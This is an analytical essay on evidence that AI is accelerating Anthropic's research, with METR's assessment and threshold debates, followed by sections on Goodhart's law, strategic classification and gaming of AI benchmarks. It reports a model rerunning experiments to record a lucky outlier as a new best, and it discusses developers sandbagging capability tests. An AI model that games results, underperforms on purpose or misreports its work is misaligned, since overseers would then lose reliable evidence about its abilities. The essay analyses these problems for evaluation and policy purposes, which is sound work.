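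Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines fit these three best, one for models trained to reason before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that setup in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

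Reasoning models came with other changes, such as more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, but none required AI to do the research. If Epoch AI is right about what drove the acceleration, human researchers can more than double the slope of a capability index by finding a better way to train models. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

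Compute is another possible cause. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview was a single data point and might have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue. This caution was warranted because people were drawing dramatic conclusions from that one point. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the jump, converts it into almost three doublings of METR's time horizon in two months, from 12 hours to 87. The conversion is valid only if the usual relationship between the two measures holds for a model unlike any before it.

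### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that the bend at Mythos Preview was not a doubling caused by AI, and none of them comes from the index.

The most direct evidence is that human researchers made the advances that Anthropic could identify as causes of the acceleration. The company interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic says this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

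Interviews are a sensible way to find out who had an important idea, but they are less good at detecting help spread over many small tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a researcher later told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. If one of those extra ideas works, the researcher can honestly claim it as a human discovery, even though nobody would have tested it without AI. This may not have happened with Mythos Preview, whose developers had weaker models to help them, but it will become a bigger problem as the tools improve.

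Anthropic's next reason is about timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Any contribution from Mythos Preview itself will show up only in its successors. This is correct, and a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview. But it also means that any warning from the index comes at least one generation late, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to catch a feedback loop early. For the same reason, a straight line in April would not have shown that Mythos Preview was harmless.

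Third, faster researchers do not make progress proportionally faster. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they were about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI (the geometric mean of their estimates). But testing ideas at scale also takes compute, and AI does not supply more of it. Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by a factor of less than 2, and that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported.

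Other estimates are far lower. METR's Thomas Kwa, also writing in a personal capacity, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{research speedup}=L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}.$$

Here $L$ is how much faster the researchers work and $C$ is how much more compute they have for research. With compute unchanged, doubling progress takes an $L$ of about 3.5. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that algorithms are only one source of progress. Under those assumptions, the required $L$ is 4 to 9 at first, and perhaps 10 after several months of faster progress, because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

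| Estimate | Researcher speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5 times |
| Cotra, at the start | about 4 to 9 times |
| Cotra, after several months | about 10 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 times |

If Anthropic's figures follow a formula of the same form, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.19 instead of 0.55. A real fourfold speedup would then make progress 1.3 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times using Greenblatt's exponent. So under one reasonable model, the staff's answers would have put Anthropic over its threshold. Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell why the estimate is so much higher.

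The fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed. Kwa tries to avoid asking people, and starts instead from Anthropic's figure that its staff were contributing 8 times as much code per person. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, the researcher speedup is the square root of 8, about 2.8. Greenblatt's formula converts that to progress about 1.8 times as fast.

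Lines of code are a flawed measure too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it counts quantity and not quality. Kwa's central estimate of the researcher speedup is about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that nobody much needed. So Anthropic's conclusion of less than a doubling in April looks reasonable, but its claim to have been very far from a doubling is much shakier.

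The last of the four reasons is that early reports of AI breakthroughs were overstated. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic looked into these claims, it found that the contributions were real, but smaller or different from what people had thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that it followed up mainly on positive claims, so it could catch exaggerated successes but was unlikely to find contributions that people had overlooked.

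### Daily use and the staff survey

Anthropic says it judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold mainly because the model, which employees had used extensively, did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to staff and observing their work.

Anthropic published some examples of the model's failures. While trying to speed up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best, which a competent engineer would know not to do. These examples explain the judgement well, but Anthropic picked them from reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model did good work.

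Outside testers reported more mixed results. In one unpublished machine-learning task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to reach the same insights. But the task was well defined and gave quick feedback, and Mythos Preview still judged the quality of its own ideas poorly.

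Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, one in 18 holding the first view would be compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of employees sharing it. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

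In May 2026, METR raised serious objections to an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Kwa recounts that in an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

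METR also thought the report had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully replace researchers. A survey about replacement wouldn't detect that speedup. The Mythos Preview survey has the same limitation, because a company could double its pace without replacing anybody.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research. But it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The conclusion was probably right even though the evidence for it was inadequate. A decision maker who replaces an index with expert judgement still has to validate that judgement, and an 18-person survey can be harder to validate than a benchmark because nobody can run it again on the same model a year later.

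### The estimates approach two

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

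"Not yet 2" and "1.97" are both true, but they give very different impressions. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty was many times larger than the 0.03 gap between the figure and the threshold.

The decision should also depend on how bad each possible error would be. Suppose there was a 40% chance that Anthropic had passed 2. Under the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, it should then have declared a crossing unless a false alarm was at least two-thirds as bad as a miss. For a threshold intended as an early warning, a false alarm should be much less serious than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed "their early warning threshold at the time".

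The next major assessment was in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic continued to rate the risk from automated research as low, because it judged that the model was still well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". METR's tests at the time were consistent with this assessment.

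Being in line with current trends is less reassuring if the trend has already steepened. A company that compares each model with its recent predecessors could double its pace over two years without any single model standing out. To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to keep comparing its current pace with the old rate.

The published estimates of acceleration rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on AI research and possible recursive self-improvement, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 and that a later card, for a Haiku model, gave about 1.7. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That is much harder to argue when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which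 raises the estimate to about 1.9.

### METR's assessment

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

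Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI part of the evidence gave an acceleration estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

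The shape of the capability scale affects how much progress appears to have accelerated. Stretching the whole scale evenly would multiply both slopes by the same amount without changing their ratio. Stretching only the upper part would make recent progress look faster. Benchmark results can't show whether the rate of progress has doubled if they can't determine which version of the scale is right.

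The comparison group also makes a big difference, as the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also inflate the ratio. The policy would guard against that by using the fastest earlier rate, but METR's baseline includes the slow period, so its 1.9 may be higher than the figure the policy calls for.

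METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though it called this figure very uncertain. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

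Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

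METR took no payment, and it could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions. But it depends on the company for access, and has said that criticising redactions could lead to it losing that access in future. Even so, review by an outside team that can read the private figures is substantially better than a company's own summary, and without METR the public would not know about the 1.97 figure.

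### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold because both conditions are met: progress is about twice as fast, and AI is probably the main reason. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is more cautious about how far results on tasks with clear answers apply to messier work, but also regards METR's central finding as significant.

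The answer depends partly on how one reads the attribution requirement. METR's central figures are a pace of 1.9 times the old rate and an AI share of 80%. AI therefore accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and alone would have brought the pace to 1.72. If AI has to cause the whole doubling, as Anthropic's explanation in April suggests, the company hasn't crossed the threshold. With an 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25. If progress only has to double overall, with AI as a plausible cause, as in Cotra's summary of the July version, 1.9 is almost at the threshold.

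A threshold that counts only AI's contribution can also miss much of the total speedup. Kwa imagines that a company's compute grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI labour alone would only just double its speed. Anthropic has a good reason to isolate AI's contribution, since better AI could speed up the research that improves it further. A government worried about how soon it must be ready for more powerful models would care about the total speedup of 5.1.

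In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. The statement shows that the company considered this likely enough to mention, but it isn't a measurement, because lawyers write such filings partly to warn investors of anything that might go wrong. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by exactly how much.

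Four days after METR's assessment, Anthropic released its next model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and again decided that the threshold for automated research did not apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers, and contrasted the decision with METR's estimate of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

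Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's other main risk judgements for the model and thinks the company's method usually leads to good decisions, but he describes that method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He thought Anthropic had decided correctly on biological risks, but he still wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. It is fair to ask the same question about automated research.

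Anthropic could address much of this concern without letting a formula make the decision. Before testing its next model, it could publish the baseline period, benchmarks, breakpoints and assumptions about difficulty, along with the range of slope ratios that would lead it to presume that the threshold had been crossed and the evidence about causes that would rebut that presumption. The Responsible Scaling Officer would still have to weigh interviews and daily experience, but could no longer choose the standard after seeing the results.

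## Why does attaching consequences to a score change it?

Once a standard is public, developers may behave differently because of it. According to Goodhart's law, this pressure can make a score a worse guide, but the law does not specify how. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, only one of which requires anyone to work against the decision maker.

### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism is that selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. If a school gives prizes for the ten best marks in one exam, some winners will have been lucky with the questions, and as a group they will probably do a bit worse next time. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

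In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores can fail for extreme ones. Suppose 3% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. Up to 97%, a higher score suggests a better model. Above 97%, a model can raise its score only by reproducing the key's mistakes, so a score of 99% suggests that it has memorised the key.

In the causal mechanism, someone raises a score by changing something that tends to accompany quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the automatic grading of AI models' answers. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so a grading program may learn to reward length. Choosing answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

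The adversarial mechanism involves someone whose goals differ from the decision maker's. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention a South Carolina teacher who gave geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because the prizewinners would have been lucky even if nobody had known about the prizes. But anyone who selects by score still has to allow for this luck before blaming a disappointing result on gaming.

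### Regression to the mean

Suppose that a score $M$ is the sum of the true quality $G$ and an unrelated error, both of which follow a bell curve. The score's reliability $\rho$ is the share of its variance that comes from true quality:

$$M=G+\varepsilon,\qquad \rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)}.$$

Because the error is unrelated to quality, the covariance of $G$ and $M$ is just the variance of $G$. If we measure both from their averages, the expected quality of a model with score $m$ is therefore

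$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,M)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)}\,m=\rho\,m.$$

If a score has a reliability of 0.8, models that score 2 standard deviations above average have a true quality of 1.6 on the same scale, on average. The other 0.4 is luck. Their true quality varies around 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so only about 16% of the models that score exactly 2 have a true quality of 2 or above, even when nobody has cheated.

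*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a decision maker can correct for it with Bayes' theorem, which here means multiplying each score by 0.8. The correction changes the order of the models only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a model with few benchmark results might score 2.2 with a reliability of 0.5. Its expected quality would then be 1.1, below the 1.6 expected of the models that scored 2.

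The correction also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that such errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if enormous errors are common enough compared with enormous differences in quality, the best scores can go with lower quality.

A simpler example shows how rare, large errors can dominate the top of a ranking. Suppose that scores are normally distributed, except that 1% of models accidentally saw the test questions in training, which raised their scores by 3 standard deviations. Half of these models would then score more than 3 standard deviations above the other models' average, compared with about one in 740 of the other models. Nearly four-fifths of the models above that level would have seen the questions.

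Consequences make the correction harder because they can change the reliability. Suppose a regulator measured the reliability of 0.8 before anything depended on the score, and some developers then began to game it by amounts unrelated to their models' quality. If this adds 0.6 to the scores' original variance of 1, the reliability falls to 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. A score 2 points above the new average (in the old units) now indicates a quality of 1.0, but a regulator still using the old reliability will estimate 1.6.

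If gaming raised every developer's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay just as informative and only fixed thresholds would be in the wrong place. Uneven gaming does more damage because it also makes the ranking less informative. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) include a similar effect in their model of benchmarks, where a question distinguishes less well between AI models as it becomes more predictable to their developers.

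### How people respond to a published rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But once parents know the school does this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between a decision maker and an applicant. The decision maker first publishes a rule. The applicant then sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change their data. An applicant whom the rule would reject does this only if acceptance is worth more than what they would have to spend, and then spends no more than is needed to be accepted.

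A decision maker who expects applicants to fake points can raise the pass mark to allow for it. Suppose that applicants deserve to pass if their honest score is at least 70, and that each of them would find a pass worth the effort of faking up to 5 points. If the school sets the pass mark at 75, exactly the right people pass. But everyone with an honest score between 70 and 75 has to fake some points to get what they deserve, and an applicant with an honest 72 who refuses to do so fails. The "social burden" of a rule is the least effort that a qualified person needs to make to pass, according to *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020).

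Hardt and colleagues find that when a rule uses several measurements, the weight of each should depend on how much it costs to fake. If each measurement costs a fixed amount per point to raise, the decision maker can do no better than weight the measurements in proportion to those costs. The number of books would then count for little, even if it used to predict success well, because books are cheap.

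Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam in Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimated costs of gaming were partly wrong. A regulator could still struggle to apply the approach, because it requires at least a rough idea of what gaming costs developers. Hardt and colleagues also prove that, for costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

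Keeping the rule secret would avoid some of this, but they don't consider secrecy a robust solution. Details leak, and outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

### Why scores pile up beside a threshold

People make the easiest change that works, so a hard threshold concentrates manipulation right beside it. Suppose that extra safety testing applies at scores of 70 and above, that scores are whole numbers, and that developers will lower a model's score by up to 5 points to avoid the testing. A developer whose model scores 72 will lower it to 69 and no further. A model at 80 is too far above the threshold for its developer to change its score, and a model at 60 is already exempt. If there were originally four models at every score, there are now 24 at 69 and none from 70 to 74. The scores are therefore least trustworthy near the threshold, where the regulator most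 needs them to be accurate.

In practice, results cluster less neatly just below the threshold, because developers can't control them exactly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who aim to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule. If a model's result varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer that wants to be 95% sure of staying below 70 has to aim for about 68.4.

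From the mid-1990s, Colombia's government used a composite poverty index to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. The index combined data on utilities, housing, demographics and education into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families at 47 or below qualified. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records for about 18 million people. Municipal officials received the formula some time after July 1997, and from 1998 far more people scored just below 47 than just above it. Household surveys that had no benefits attached showed no such difference.

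Camacho and Conover blame much of this on local politicians, who could win votes by getting more people into the programme. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It also seemed smaller where more people read newspapers or where there were more community organisations, which makes sense if officials there were more afraid of exposure. A regulator should therefore consider who else gains from a score besides the people or companies it describes.

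Some of the manipulated scores were far below the cutoff of 47. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31. A search only for scores clustered at 47 would have missed these cases. Recalculating the index would seldom have helped either, because most of the recorded scores matched the recorded answers. The more likely problem was that the answers were false.

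A more gradual rule would weaken the incentive to cluster at one point. For example, the chance of extra testing could rise steadily from zero at a score of 60 to certainty at 80. Lowering a score by one point within that range would then save a developer an average of 5% of the cost of testing, whereas under a hard threshold one point could save all of it. But every developer between 60 and 80 would have a small reason to game the score, including those that would have had none under a hard threshold.

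### Effort moves to what is measured

Consequences also affect work a score leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics thought they would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and that a fixed salary would be better.

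Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a homeowner who hires a builder to show that the critics could be right. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and without care the job is worthless. For a fixed fee, the builder is willing to put in a reasonable amount of effort and doesn't mind how it is divided between punctuality and care. In this model, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all of that effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

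Most real builders have some professional pride, so the shift would rarely be total. More generally, incentives for one task should be weaker when other tasks that compete for the same attention are harder to measure. The opposite can hold when tasks support each other. If teaching basic skills makes advanced ones easier to teach, there is more reason to reward the basic skills.

An AI developer's safety team faces a similar choice. If a regulator attaches heavy consequences to hacking tests and has no test for whether a model evades oversight, a manager has good reason to move staff from the second problem to the first. The hacking results may then show real improvement while the model becomes more dangerous overall. Besides weaker incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restricting activities that compete with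 the unmeasurable ones. A regulator might, for instance, require a developer to keep some staff working only on dangers that nobody can yet test well.

### Does combining components protect a score?

Campbell's hope that several imperfect indicators would be harder to corrupt than one seems reasonable, but a simple model shows that it depends on the indicators. As an illustration, suppose that moving component $i$ by $e_i$ points, with no real change in the AI model, costs $c_ie_i^2/2$. Each additional point then costs more than the last. The composite score is a weighted sum with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a developer needs to move it by $D$ points. The developer's problem is

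$$\min_{e}\ \sum_i \frac{c_ie_i^2}{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_ie_i=D.$$

The cheapest plan moves each component in proportion to $w_i/c_i$, and the total cost is

$$\frac{D^2}{2\sum_i w_i^2/c_i}.$$

Here are the results for equally weighted components, where a hard component has $c=1$ and an easy one has $c=0.1$:

| Components | Least cost of gaming |
|---|---|
| One hard | 0.50 $D^2$ |
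| Four hard | 2.00 $D^2$ |
| One hard, one easy | 0.18 $D^2$ |
| Four hard, one easy | 0.89 $D^2$ |

Gaming a composite of four hard components takes four times as much effort as gaming a single hard one. But adding an easy component to a single hard one cuts the effort by almost two-thirds, because the developer does most of its gaming on the easy component. To raise the composite by 1 point, it moves the easy component by 1.82 points and the hard one by only 0.18. More components help only if none is easy to move. With equal weights, a second component protects the score only if it is at least a third as hard to move as the first.

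Unequal weights can limit the damage. If the hard component has ten times the weight of the easy one, gaming costs 0.55 $D^2$, slightly more than with the hard component alone. Hardt and colleagues found the same principle, which is to weight measurements by how much they cost to fake. Equal weights and PCA both ignore those costs. But a component that is hard to fake may be a poor measure of danger, so a regulator might have to choose between a score that is harder to game and one that is more informative.

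The model assumes that a developer has to manipulate each component separately, but sometimes a single action affects all of them. For example, a developer that wants a low score could test its AI system with too small a token budget. This might lower every benchmark result, in which case four components would offer no more protection than one.

How easily a composite score can be gamed also depends on how its components are combined. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat a leaderboard as an election in which each dataset's results count as a vote. They calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model in first place. On MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects, the median was 16 subjects (28%) when the leaderboard used a plain average and 44.5 (78%) when it used the mean win rate, the average share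 of other models that a model beats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks, the figures were 13 (54%) and 22 (92%).

A likely reason is that a near-perfect result on one subject can raise a plain average a long way, while a win rate gives no extra credit for winning by a large margin. Gordienko and colleagues assume that every dataset takes the same effort to train on, so a leaderboard with many easy targets could be easier to game than these figures suggest. They also study reaching first place, not passing a fixed threshold. A win rate would work poorly with a threshold because it changes whenever someone adds other models to the list.

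Separate measurements may be more useful as checks on each other than as parts of an average. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) considers a review in which any one of several independent checks can expose a false claim. If each check has a 50% chance of catching it, a false claim gets past four checks only about 6% of the time. Averaging doesn't provide this protection, because a suspicious result on one benchmark only moves the total up or down. This is another reason to look for implausible differences between components before combining them.

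### Which way developers push the score

Most of what people know about gaming tests comes from exams, where everyone wants a high mark. AI developers often want high scores too, because benchmark results are "an important lever for marketing" (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). A regulatory threshold can reverse this incentive and lead developers to make their models score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

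A company could want a high result in its advertising and a low one in its regulatory filing. These incentives partly offset each other if both documents have to use the same result, but not if the company can test different versions of a model or use different settings. A regulator could require developers to disclose every result they publish elsewhere and explain any difference from the filing.

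Lowering a score is usually much easier than raising it, since any model that can answer a question correctly can also answer it wrongly. In the simplest cost model that Hardt and colleagues use, raising a measurement costs money and lowering it is free. This is harmless in an exam, where nobody gains by failing, but in a regulatory test where a low score is an advantage, only the risk of losing customers, a good reputation or a legal case deters gaming.

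A regulator could try to compensate by lowering its threshold. If developers can hide up to 5 points, a threshold of 65 would catch the models whose true score is 70 or above. But an honest developer whose model scores 67 would have to go through the extra testing, while a dishonest competitor with an equally capable model would avoid it.

Audits that measure harm directly have a similar weakness. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers an audit that scores the content on an online platform. If a detector gives different scores to two versions of a post that mean the same thing, the platform can show the lower-scoring one. Its measured harm then falls, though its users see equally harmful material.

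### When a rule produces real improvement

People can respond to a rule by improving as well as by gaming it. A student who studies for a test, for example, raises their score and also learns something. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes the two by cause and effect: improvement changes the quality that the decision maker cares about, while gaming changes only the prediction of it. Some cases fall in between. The education writer Daniel Koretz lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want only the first three, which are working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall between these and the last kind, cheating.

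A composite score can encourage improvement even when each of its components alone would encourage cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, imagine a class with a test and homework. For simplicity, suppose that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone. If only one of them counts, cheating on it raises the grade faster than studying. If each counts for half, studying raises the grade by 2 points an hour and either kind of cheating by 1.5, so the student studies.

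This works for any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points, no set of weights would make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule that never penalises better results can get the student to study, some weighted sum can too. The teacher can therefore use a simple formula, but it needs components that studying raises together and that cheating or copying can raise only one at a time.

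A score that developers want to be high may well meet this condition. A better training method tends to improve results on many benchmarks, whereas training on one benchmark's questions mainly improves that one. A capability score that brings extra duties meets the condition much less well, because one act of sandbagging can lower all its components, while a real safety improvement may lower none of them. Developers can honestly escape the duties only by making the model less capable, and therefore less useful. To reward safety work, a rule would have to measure the danger itself or the safeguards against it.

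The regulator would also have to know which measurements improve because a model has become safer. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites a result that designing incentives for real improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. It also proposes using people's responses to learn which measurements matter. For example, after developers worked to improve two safety measurements, the regulator could have specialists probe the models by hand. If models that improved on the first measurement were safer, but those that improved on the second were not, the regulator would have good reason to drop the second.

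## How have AI test scores been distorted?

Few AI benchmarks have legal consequences yet, so most of the evidence about distorted scores comes from companies that want high scores to win customers. A score can change without any change in the model's real ability because of which results the developer publishes, how it trains the model, how testers set up the test, or whether the model detects that it is being tested. Much of this distortion is accidental, but it still affects composite scores.

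### Selective reporting

The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, the site whose public votes agree so closely with the ECI. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled the site's anonymous match-ups from January to March 2025 to find models that companies were testing under aliases. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. It tested another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Google tested 10. The sample contained no private tests by academic labs.

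The site published a score only for the model that a developer released. A developer could therefore test many variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other results unpublished. This raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected error of the best of $N$ scores is

$$E[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N)]=a_N\,\sigma.$$

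For errors that follow a bell curve, $a_N$ is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Several members of the team work for the AI company Cohere, and they tested this on Cohere's own models. They entered the same version of Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling the site's operators that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

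The operators, now called Arena, replied that their policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. They pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. They estimated that private testing raises a score by only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in.

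Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the gain from testing many variants. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its main text. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena objects that the spread of scores in it was arbitrary. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points by luck. Arena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible if each score is based on more votes.

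But the main criticism still stands despite the overlapping margins of error, because a developer that keeps only its best result is exploiting random error. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena didn't address this point in its first response.

New votes also can't correct the score of a variant that suits voters' taste without being more capable. The site's operators said Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They thought Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version to the site. More votes would only have confirmed the customised version's high score, because people did like its answers.

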